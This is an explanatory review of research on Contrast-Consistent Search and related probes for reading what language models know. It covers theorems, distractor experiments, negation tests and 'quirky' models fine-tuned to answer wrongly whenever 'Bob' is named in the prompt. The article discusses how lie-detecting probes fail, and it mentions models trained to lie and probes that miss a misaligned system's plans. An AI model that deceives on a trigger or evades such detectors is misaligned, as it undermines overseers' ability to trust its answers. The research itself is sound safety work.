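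For 600 yes-or-no questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, a number with 181 digits, and every set can have zero loss. Only one set is entirely correct, and one other is its exact reversal.

### Changing the answers without changing the loss

Theorem 2 proves that a probe for truth does no better than its rivals even at the nonzero losses that trained probes reach in practice. The proof starts from any probe and any set of answers we would like to get instead. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the one we want, we replace its probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This reverses the answer to that question and leaves the loss unchanged.

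Suppose a probe answers three questions correctly. To get a probe that outputs "Yes" whenever a question mentions cats, we only have to change the second answer.

| Question | p⁺ and p⁻ before | Answer before | p⁺ and p⁻ after | Answer after | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.02 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0.2, 0.7 | No | 0.8, 0.3 | Yes | 0.05 |
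| Are whales fish? | 0.1, 0.9 | No | 0.1, 0.9 | No | 0.01 |

The table uses the corrected confidence term, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. With the original term, the loss for the second question would rise from 0.05 to 0.10, so the theorem holds only with the corrected term.

A low loss by itself is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth rather than some other property. Any reason to expect the probe to find truth must come from elsewhere, such as how the model arranges its activations or how training searches them.

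### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that these probes exist as mathematical functions, not that a weighted sum of the activations can express them or that training would find them. The probe that CCS learns depends on the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and the researchers saw no sound argument that any of these favours a probe for knowledge.

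Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency rule in a language model. The number of letters in a question satisfies it in theory, but would not mislead CCS if the model's activations contained no direction for it. The theorems show that the loss alone does not single out truth, but only experiments can test whether models contain few other features that satisfy the rule.

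### When a linear probe can fit arbitrary answers

Neither team calculates when a linear probe could reproduce an arbitrary set of answers, but linear algebra gives a rough condition. The estimate below is an inference from the training set sizes, and nobody has tested it directly.

To get a loss near zero, the probe needs a positive score for one text in each pair and a negative score for the other. Once all the signs are right, making the weights larger pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. Each activation vector puts one condition on the weights, and a probe has about as many weights as the activation has dimensions. If there are fewer activation vectors than dimensions, and the vectors point in sufficiently different directions, some set of weights will satisfy all the conditions, whichever answer we choose for each pair. If the group means are subtracted first, the only added requirement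 is that the answers include at least one "Yes" and one "No".

Burns and colleagues had 600 training questions for most datasets. With a single prompt, these make 600 contrast pairs, or 1,200 activation vectors. Their standard setup trained on all of a dataset's prompts together, nine on average, which gives 600 × 9 × 2 = 10,800 vectors. The activations have 1,024 dimensions in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J.

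| Training set | Activation vectors | Vectors per dimension, UnifiedQA | Vectors per dimension, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, one prompt | 1,200 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 600 questions, nine prompts | 10,800 | 10.5 | 2.6 |

With one prompt, a probe on GPT-J could probably fit any set of answers. UnifiedQA is just past the simple limit, but a linear classifier can still fit most labellings of randomly placed points until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. With nine prompts, both models exceed that ratio.

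However, the figure for nine prompts overstates the difficulty. A property of the question doesn't change with the wording of the prompt, and the activations for nine wordings of one question are probably similar. If they were nearly identical, the extra prompts would add hardly any new conditions.

The theorems thus come closest to describing real probes when training uses a single prompt, as it did in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. They also tried several prompts per dataset and saw no major effect on accuracy, which suggests that the ability to fit arbitrary answers does not cause the method's failures in practice. A probe that had memorised arbitrary answers would also do no better than guessing on new questions, whereas the probes in the 2022 paper were accurate on test data. Training evidently finds some features more readily than others, and the experiments examine which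 ones.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers used the same three models as in their comparison of CCS with PCA: T5, its instruction-trained version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla, which is not instruction-trained. They took activations from the encoder's output for T5 and T5-FLAN-XXL, and from layer 30 of 80 for Chinchilla.

Each experiment compared a default prompt with one that differed only in wording. In most cases, the researchers scored every probe against both the right answers and the distracting feature they had added. They again report all 50 runs of each method, with untrained random probes as a floor and a supervised probe as a ceiling.

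The ceiling is the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data. A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit its training labels even if the activations contain little information about them. A high ceiling therefore does not show that the correct answers could still be read from the activations after the prompt changed.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

The first experiment used film reviews from IMDB. The default text gives a review and ends with a statement that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". The modified version adds one more word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The word has no connection with the review, and both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word.

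On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods classified the default reviews well. After the researchers added "Banana" to some reviews and "Shed" to others, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the reviews by the added word with high accuracy. A substantial number of CCS runs did so perfectly, but others did not, although the runs differed only in their starting weights.

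Some of the remaining CCS probes matched neither the sentiment nor the added word. Filan asked Varma what these probes detected, and Varma did not know. The team had looked at how such probes sorted individual examples and tried to describe the groups, but found this hard. Varma attributed the differences between runs to the loss's many local minima, which are solutions that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

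Varma recalled that in this experiment the probes with lower loss were the ones that detected the added word. If so, the 2022 rule of keeping the run with the lowest loss would have chosen a "Banana" detector, and the low loss would have made it look like the most trustworthy result.

The outcome depended on the model and the dataset:

| Model | IMDB (film reviews) | BoolQ (questions about a passage) | DBpedia (topic of a text) |
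|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Methods find the added word | Similar, but accuracy is low even without the word | PCA and k-means find the right answers, CCS finds either |
| T5 | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracy | All unsupervised methods are near chance |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant, though CCS sometimes finds the word | More resistant, though CCS sometimes finds the word | More resistant, though CCS sometimes finds the word |

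The DBpedia result on Chinchilla is an exception that supports the general claim. PCA showed that the right answer accounted for most of the variation there and the added word for less. Truth was therefore the more prominent feature, and PCA and k-means found it.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, found the same basic effect in Mistral-7B, an openly available model, when they repeated the experiment with pairs of random words. Average accuracy on sentiment was 53% for CCS and 51% for PCA, while a supervised probe reached 94%. Because they held back 30% of the data for testing, the supervised result is better evidence than the original ceiling that the information about sentiment was still there and the unsupervised methods missed it.

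### How a probe can report a word that both texts contain

The result looks impossible at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that detected "Banana" would give both texts in a "Banana" pair a probability of 1. The consistency term for that pair would be [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1, five times the total loss of the best constant guess, so CCS should avoid such a probe. PCA should not detect the word at all, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two texts share.

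Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, raised this puzzle in the online discussion of the paper. Rohin Shah, one of its authors, answered that the probes had learned a combination of the added word and the label ("positive" or "negative"). The combination is an exclusive-or, which here is true if the text contains either "Banana" or "positive", but not both.

Suppose an activation holds three numbers. The first is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", the second is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the third is 1 if the exclusive-or is true and −1 if it is false. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the "positive" texts, (0, 1, 0), from each of them, and does the same for the "negative" texts, whose mean is (0, −1, 0).

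| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting the group mean | Probe on the third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | near 0 |
| negative. Banana | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | near 1 |
| positive. Shed | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | near 1 |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) | near 0 |

Normalisation removes the second number, which holds the label, as intended. It does not change the third number, which holds the exclusive-or, because half of the texts in each group end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the exclusive-or averages to zero within each group.

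A probe that reads only the third number has a loss near zero. In a "Banana" pair, it gives the "positive" text a probability near 0 and the "negative" text a probability near 1, so the answer is "negative". In a "Shed" pair, the probabilities are reversed, so the answer is "positive". The probabilities are consistent and confident in every pair, but the answers depend only on which word the researchers added. PCA and k-means find the same feature. When we subtract the "negative" text's numbers from the "positive" text's, the first number cancels, and the third gives −2 for "Banana" and +2 for "Shed".

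This is the probe from Theorem 1, with h as the choice of word. Laurito and colleagues derive the more general result that if a model represents a combination of the label and any other feature that varies between questions, that combination will differ within the pairs even when the feature itself does not.

Better normalisation of the same kind cannot easily solve the problem, because the feature CCS is supposed to find also combines the label with something else. Whether "positive" is the right label depends on both the label and the sentiment of the review. A procedure that removed every combination involving the label would therefore remove the right answer too.

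### Whether models really encode such combinations

A linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or from the word and the label alone, because no weighted sum of the first two numbers in the example separates the first and last rows of the table from the middle two. The model's activations must therefore already contain something like the third number.

Marks at first found it very implausible that a model would represent such a useless combination, and set out to disprove it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). The test used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Marks trained linear probes to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. These and similar probes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on test data in every case, including one with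 "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and Marks conceded that Shah had been right.

Researchers disagree about why models represent the exclusive-or of two features. Shah suggested that it can be useful, because a model that represents two features and their exclusive-or can read any logical combination of the two with a weighted sum. One commenter proposed that the cause is interference. A model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and even a small systematic difference is enough for a probe to detect the exclusive-or. Varma gave Filan a similar explanation, that the model entangles one concept with another while it processes the text.

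Filan asked whether an untrained network would show the same effect, and Varma had not checked. Marks had run a related test by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they detected the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75% accuracy. A probe can reach 75% by checking whether at least one of the words is present, which is right in three of the four cases. The exclusive-or therefore seems to come from something the model learned, and not just from passing text through a large random network.

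We can accept the explanation without settling the cause. CCS chooses between the two answers using a weighted sum of the difference within each pair. If it sorts the reviews perfectly by the added word, that difference must depend on the word, so the model represents the word and the label in combination.

It is less clear why this combination was so prominent. In Marks's data, the presence of "not" and of "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth. But in the "Banana" experiment, normalisation had removed the label and subtraction had removed the word, which left fewer other prominent features besides their combination. Varma also pointed out that Chinchilla had not been trained to follow instructions. An unexpected word may disrupt such a model so much that it starts predicting more bananas instead of dealing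 with the review. This fits the finding that T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant.

Under this explanation, every property of the text that a model combines with the answer word produces a feature that obeys the consistency rule. There could then be about as many candidates as there are such properties, rather than the few truth-like features Burns hoped for. Marks and Shah both expected most of these combinations to be weak, which would reduce the number that CCS is likely to find, but neither gave a way to predict which ones would be strong.

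### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues accepted that no real dataset would end half of its texts in "Banana". Their second experiment replaced the random word with a person's opinion. They introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and wrote that everyone copies her answers. After each review, they randomly added either that Alice thinks it is positive or that she thinks it is negative. They then added the question "What do you think?" and the usual "positive" or "negative".

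On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time CCS behaved like PCA and k-means, and its results did not split between runs. The pattern was similar for BoolQ and DBpedia and for T5. It also appeared in every layer of Chinchilla the researchers examined, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided it.

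The researchers varied how often the text repeated Alice's opinion, from not at all to seven times, with additions such as "She says it's clearly positive." One statement was enough for Chinchilla and T5. For T5-FLAN-XXL, one statement had too weak an effect to see clearly, so the researchers used five in their main results, and even then the CCS runs were divided. They suspect that instruction training made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that results from models without such training may exaggerate how easily CCS goes wrong on the assistants people use.

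A probe that predicts Alice's opinion may not have found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that it may only detect whether two words match. The text states Alice's view as "positive" or "negative" and later offers one of the same words as the answer, so the answer repeats Alice's word in exactly one text of each contrast pair. A probe that detects this repetition would be perfectly consistent and would always predict Alice's opinion, even if the model did not represent her as a person.

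Another possibility, which Varma mentioned in the interview with Filan, is that the probe reflects what the model was about to output rather than anything it represents about Alice or the review. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice, so a model that predicts text well should expect her word to come next.

The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A version in which Alice said that she loved or hated the film would at least remove the matching words. Which one is correct hardly affects whether CCS works as intended, because a user wants to know the sentiment of the review, and the probe fails to give it under all three explanations. It matters more to anyone who takes the result as proof that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated people.

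### Alice's dislike of capitalism

The third experiment avoids the matching words by leaving Alice's opinion on the final question unstated. It uses DBpedia, and the task is to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt begins with three worked examples that Alice has answered. In the default version, all her answers are right. In the modified version, she answers wrongly whenever the right answer is "Company", and the prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid the word. A fourth text follows. In one half of the contrast pair Alice chooses option 1, and in the other she chooses option 2.

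Half of the texts were about companies, and the other half were spread over the remaining 13 topics. A probe that found the true topic should be right on both halves. A probe that predicted Alice's answer should be wrong about companies and right about everything else, for an overall accuracy of about 50%. The usual rule for choosing a probe's sign would have hidden this pattern, because reversing the probe would also give about 50%. The researchers therefore chose the sign using only the texts not about companies.

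On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer for texts about companies. These probes did relatively well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed. The rest mostly gave the true topic. PCA and k-means remained accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues reasonably warn that these two methods were still at risk, because a plot of the activations under the modified prompt shows four clusters that could be divided by either the true answer or Alice's.

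Support from other models is weak:

- On T5, CCS reached only about 60% on texts that were not about companies, with either prompt. The researchers concluded that the probe had mostly learned whether a text was about a company at all.
- On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high on both kinds of text with both prompts, so Alice's attitude had no visible effect. The researchers suspected that repeating her opinion might change this, but did not try it.
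- Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce the result on three other models and could not. CCS stayed accurate on all of them.

The effect therefore appeared with one of three methods on one of the six models the two teams tested. The team also tested whether CCS would find other people's beliefs in a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken views. The resulting probes were mostly inconsistent and had low accuracy, and the team drew no firm conclusion from them.

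The experiment with Alice's stated opinion gives a clear and repeatable result, but the two matching words are a trivial explanation for it. The result of the anti-capitalist experiment is harder to explain away, though much less reliable.

The Alice prompt does test something that Burns and colleagues wanted to show with their misleading prefix. It states that Alice will avoid "Company" in the next example, so the most likely continuation is a wrong answer. CCS is supposed to recover the right answer in this situation. On Chinchilla, it succeeded with some random starting weights and failed with others, and a user without labels would have had no obvious way to tell which probes had succeeded.

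### Three ways of asking the same questions

The last of these experiments adds no distracting feature. It uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Each text gives a question and an answer, which is true or false at random, and the contrast pair labels that answer "True" or "False". The researchers compared three prompts:

- The default prompt contains only the question, the answer and the request for a label.
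- The "literal" prompt first gives an instruction to take each question literally, to research it carefully and to avoid common myths.
- The "professor" prompt presents the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. Earlier researchers had found that this wording made a model's own answers more truthful.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the professor and literal prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The improvement did not depend on the professor, since it also occurred with the literal prompt. Results on the other models were less systematic. On T5, most accuracies were near chance with every prompt, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, the clearest gain was for k-means with the professor prompt.

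Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to irrelevant details, since a method that detected knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for literal answers. They add that nobody has a principled way to choose the best prompt for eliciting what a model knows. Without labels, researchers cannot pick the most accurate prompt.

The practical point is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about prominent features. The dataset is about myths, so an instruction to avoid myths is relevant to it. With the default prompt, the model may represent what people commonly believe, and the instruction may lead it to represent what is correct. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS needs a model that actively evaluates whether a text is true, and a prompt can affect whether the model does this. The poor result with the default prompt could therefore mean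 that CCS missed the model's representation of truth, or that the model barely had one. A supervised probe scored on a separate test set could distinguish these cases, but the published supervised scores come from training data.

### How well "most prominent" describes CCS

The claim is nearly true by definition for PCA, which is designed to find the most prominent feature. The experiments also show that this feature is often not the right one.

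For CCS, the claim is only approximately right. In the DBpedia experiment with random words, the right answer was more prominent than the added word on Chinchilla, yet some CCS runs found the added word. In the anti-capitalist experiment, the runs split almost evenly. CCS also found truth in Schouten and Bloem's cases where truth was only the second or fourth most prominent direction. CCS seems to settle on one of several prominent features that fit its loss, and the starting weights partly determine which one.

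Prominence also explains the successes of CCS. Filan raised an argument similar to Burns's, that tracking truth helps a model predict text, and Varma agreed that truth may often be the most prominent feature for simple statements. The accuracy figures of Burns and colleagues are what we would expect if truth was often the most prominent feature in their datasets.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the 2022 results than about what to expect on new questions. If CCS finds truth only where truth is prominent, its accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence of its accuracy on subjects where something else might stand out more. The loss does not show when this happens, and in the "Banana" experiment it was apparently misleading.

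### How artificial the distractors are

A defender of CCS can reply that the researchers made the method fail by using texts no one would write. They assigned "Banana" and Alice's opinions at random to exactly half of the texts, which maximizes the variance of a distractor. A feature that is 1 in a share q of the texts and −1 in the rest has variance 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when q is one half, 0.36 when q is one tenth and 0.04 when q is one hundredth. The combination of a rare feature with the label would therefore add much less variation to the paired differences, and CCS would be less likely to find it.

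The objection is a reason to expect such failures less often, but it does not remove the problem. The team replied that real data can contain patterns nobody has noticed. For example, a set of questions might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why". Researchers can balance or remove a pattern they know about, but otherwise they can detect the failure only by comparing the probe's answers with correct labels, and CCS is meant for questions that have none. Later work also weakens the charge of artificiality. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with more natural features, such as political leaning and toxicity.

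Researchers add the artificial distractors themselves, so they know the feature's value for every text and can measure whether a probe has found it, even if they do not know the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts as checks that any future method should pass. A method that fails on "Banana" and "Shed" is clearly not finding what the model knows, though passing would show only that it ignores the distractors someone thought to include.

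## Whether a probe can tell the model's own beliefs from someone else's

A probe that ignored every distractor could still report the beliefs of someone other than the model. A language model can write as a doctor or an astrologer, and each character's opinions follow the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values roughly as well as the model's own beliefs would. Burns expected only a few such truth-like features, while his critics expected many and doubted that anyone could tell which one was the model's own. The best evidence against the critics comes from models that researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. Probes often recovered the right answers from these models, but later detectors did much worse on models trained to lie.

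### Sentences with "not" in them

Anyone who believes that the earth orbits the sun should reject the claim that it doesn't. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used this as a basic test of whether a probe reads beliefs. They first tested a supervised probe on LLaMA 30b, Meta's 33-billion-parameter model.

That probe followed a design by Azaria and Mitchell, who had collected labelled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann added a set about capitals, trained small neural networks on all but one subject and tested them on that one. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated some statements about facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

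| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three late layers. A probe for truth should have stayed near 82% accuracy on the negated facts. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong on a negation whenever it was right on the original. The results lie between the two, so the probes had learned something that tracks truth in plain statements but less reliably in negated ones.

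Later researchers largely fixed this problem for supervised probes. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler cite the failure on negations. They present a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

CCS should have had an advantage here because its loss compares a statement with its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann made contrast pairs from the original statements and their negations and normalised the two groups separately.

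| Layer of 60 | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average probability, original statements | Average probability, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The losses are far below the 0.20 that a constant guess would get, but the probe's answers are only about as accurate as chance. About half of the statements in each group were true, so a probe for truth would have averaged about 0.5 in both groups. At layers 56 and 60, the probe had learned to detect the word "not" instead of truth.

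Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but the blogger Robert Huben had already described how it could fail. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for 99% of the original statements and −1 for the rest, while for the negated statements it is −1 for 99% and 1 for the rest. The group means are 0.98 and −0.98. Subtracting them leaves 0.02 for a typical original statement and −0.02 for a typical negated one. A probe that gives this coordinate a weight of 200 then assigns the two statements probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02.

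Burns replied to Huben by email that in practice the method seemed to work rather than find such features. That was a fair description of his own datasets, but not of this one. The probes in the table were small neural networks, which can get around the subtraction in more ways than a linear probe can, although Levinstein and Herrmann saw similar results across the variants they tried. Schouten and Bloem's later results on the locations of cities show that CCS does not always fail on simple statements.

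### What consistency can rule out

Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that a better normalisation might fix this failure. They had a more general objection, which starts from the fact that the probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to one. Take the proposition that a statement x is true and also has some property P, such as being widely believed:

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

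A probe could satisfy the consistency rule by tracking something other than truth, such as whether a statement is both true and widely believed. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that consistency alone cannot isolate truth.

The equation is correct, but it requires the probe to apply a different test to each sentence in a pair. The probe must check whether x is true and widely believed for the original, and whether x is false *or* not widely believed for the negation. A probe that applied the same test to both sentences would often break the rule. In the table below, 1 means that a sentence passes the test.

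| Kind of statement | "True and widely believed" (statement, negation) | "Widely believed" (statement, negation) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Common myth | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Fact that few people know | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each pair with two zeros has a CCS loss of 1, so a question set with enough myths and obscure facts would give the mixed property a high loss. But popular belief alone satisfies CCS on myths as easily as on well-known facts, and it fails only where people have no opinion. Burns hoped to detect this alternative with questions that no human can answer.

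*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests coherence more strictly by placing a premise, affirmed or negated, before each hypothesis. It argues that a probe that assigns incoherent truth values has failed to reveal belief. The test can rule out a bad probe, but a probe that tracks the beliefs of a coherent fictional character would pass.

Levinstein and Herrmann also separate information from belief. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and invests according to his own view. In the same way, a probe can extract correct answers from activations that the model uses for something else. Following Harding's work, they would count a pattern of activations as a representation of truth only if the pattern carries information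 about truth, the model uses the pattern for its task, and the pattern can be wrong.

The CCS loss also distorts degrees of belief. A probe that assigns the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by moving them to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. At best, CCS can therefore show which answer a model favors, but not how confident the model is.

Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude from this that language models lack beliefs. They considered the question largely empirical and, like Burns, thought that tracking what is true could help a model predict text.

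### How many characters a model could hold

In the simplest version of Burns's plan, researchers have to distinguish the model's belief from human opinion and perhaps from a misaligned system's view. Huben thought a model that is good at role-play could instead contain hundreds of superhuman viewpoints, such as an anarcho-syndicalist one and a "banal-liberal" one. These would overlap and disagree in complicated ways, and the majority could be wrong. He thought the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the other viewpoints, and wanted someone to test this.

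Huben also pointed out that Burns and colleagues had scored CCS against correct answers, which measures latent knowledge only if the model's beliefs match the facts. He worried that CCS might work on factual questions but do worse on a question such as whether the system plans to kill everyone.

A commenter under Burns's essay thought that even a few thousand truth-like features was an optimistic estimate. The argument uses an artificial model in which every fact has its own coordinate. Stating the fact sets that coordinate to 1, denying it sets it to −1, and all the other coordinates stay at 0. If a probe gives each coordinate a weight of either 1 or −1, a statement and its denial always get opposite scores of equal size, so every choice of weights gives a truth-like probe. There are 2³ = 8 such probes for three facts and 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number, for 300 facts. Labelling one fact settles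 only one weight, so picking out the right probe would mean labelling every fact.

The commenter thought real networks were unlikely to store facts this way. But a network might store them in groups, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. With 100 independent groups, truth would be one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. The problem grows with the number of groups that vary independently, which the commenter did not measure. Roger used recursive CCS to find 20 perpendicular probes, and they gave largely the same answers. This is weak evidence that ordinary question sets contain less variety.

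The same commenter suggested a way to avoid choosing among the features. Researchers could treat a new plan as dangerous if *any* consistent and prominent probe separates it from plans that are obviously good. If the model's own belief is among the candidates, this test never misses a plan that the model considers bad, but it also rejects harmless plans that some simulated person would dislike. If there really are 2³⁰⁰ candidates, some probe will separate almost any new plan from the good ones. The commenter acknowledged that the proposal therefore needs a good way to exclude irrelevant features.

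Farquhar and colleagues argued that the problem would be worse in more capable models. They expected a model behind a superintelligent agent to simulate many other agents, some of them equally intelligent, and to represent their knowledge much as it represents its own. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, so the number of dimensions would not limit the candidates for the model's own belief to a handful. Some candidates might appear only under particular prompts, and the model's own belief might not be among them.

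One of their examples is an agent that wonders whether it is wrong about some claim. To work this out, it might simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong about that claim but agrees with the agent on everything else. A probe for the copy's beliefs would give the same answers as a probe for the agent's beliefs on every other question. Burns's test would not help tell the two probes apart, because the copy is no less confident than the agent on questions beyond human knowledge.

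This argument is a forecast about systems that did not exist in 2023. The team found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from that of simulated agents. If so, a search method would have to look for that difference, because both kinds of knowledge are consistent. The team tried to think of a property that would distinguish them but could not.

A reader of the team's critique questioned whether a model that has only been pretrained has beliefs of its own. Such a model learns to imitate human writers, so the reader expected it to contain only simulated people. The closest thing to latent knowledge would be a kind of average human opinion, before the model adjusts it to the writer it is imitating. The reader would look for this about halfway through the layers.

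### The political experiment

The DeepMind team had expected CCS to pick up the mistaken beliefs of a political group, but the probes in that experiment were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. The team considered several explanations:

- Their hypothesis was wrong.
- Chinchilla, which they used for most of the experiments, was too weak to notice the pattern. They thought this moderately likely.
- Their code contained a bug, which they also thought moderately likely.
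- CCS had not found a robust direction of any kind. They called this likely.
- The probes did not carry over from the training statements to those the team used to interpret them. This definitely happened, and may explain the result.

They still thought their hypothesis was about 90% to 95% likely to be correct, except for one member who put it at 75%. These estimates were lower than before the experiment, but high for a hypothesis that had just failed a direct test. Their confidence must have come mostly from the conceptual argument.

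### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a case in which they knew what each of two characters, Alice and Bob, would answer. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob.

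Bob's mistakes follow rules. When checking addition problems, he accepts an answer only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, he says yes if it is the region's largest city. The model can therefore answer as Bob without working out the correct answer, and the question is whether its activations still contain the correct answer when it responds as Bob.

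The researchers considered three possibilities. The model might represent each character's knowledge only when the prompt names that character, which would leave nothing for a probe to recover from Bob's prompts. It might represent both characters' knowledge all the time. Or, in what they called the "Chameleon" hypothesis, it might always represent the truth, or the view of a typical character, and adjust its output to suit whoever the prompt names.

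They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In a harder version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, such as sums with large numbers. This imitates a situation in which people can check easy answers but must rely on the probe for hard ones. They scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

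share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87.

| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
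| Difference between the true and false averages | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference between averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

All seven methods recovered more than half of the gap in both tests. The best one had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, and the figure for CCS works out at about 0.71. Where Alice and Bob disagreed, probes trained on Alice's answers usually still gave her answers when the prompt named Bob, so the activations contained the truth even though the model was about to output a different answer.

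Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's improvement over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on data like the probe's training set. This rule doesn't require labels from Bob's prompts, so it could also work where nobody knows the right answers.

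One clear advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their performance on Alice's easy questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well. The performance of supervised probes was much harder to predict this way. A user could therefore use questions with known answers to judge how far to trust a CCS probe on other questions, although its accuracy was lower to begin with.

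### Training on everything

The main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can train on questions nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues tested whether this helps by training CCS and PCA on all the prompts, including Bob's and the hard ones, and using labels only to settle the sign. On Bob's hard questions, the share recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for PCA. They conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

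A likely reason is that the full data contain two characters whose answers follow different rules, so the name in the prompt varies much as "Banana" and "Shed" did. The experiment does not isolate this cause. Training only on Alice's easy questions removes the variation, but it requires knowing which questions are safe to include, which is a form of supervision.

Varied wording caused similar trouble. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template and none of it with a mixture of at least ten. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When the researchers put the varied texts into a standard frame that ended by asking whether the statement was correct, CCS recovered 52% of the gap.

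### What the quirky models leave open

Alice is always right in these experiments, so her beliefs match both the truth and whatever the model itself believes. A probe that still gives Alice's answers on Bob's prompts could be tracking any of the three, though not Bob's view. The experiment therefore resolves the worry that a model in character loses its representation of the truth, but not the DeepMind team's worry about a second character who is nearly always right.

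*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a related ambiguity. A probe fitted only on cases where a model gives the answer it was told to give cannot distinguish that answer from the truth. The probe can then fail in other contexts, even though a different linear probe could recover the truth there. In the quirky models, probes at the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but nothing in the training data guaranteed that they would.

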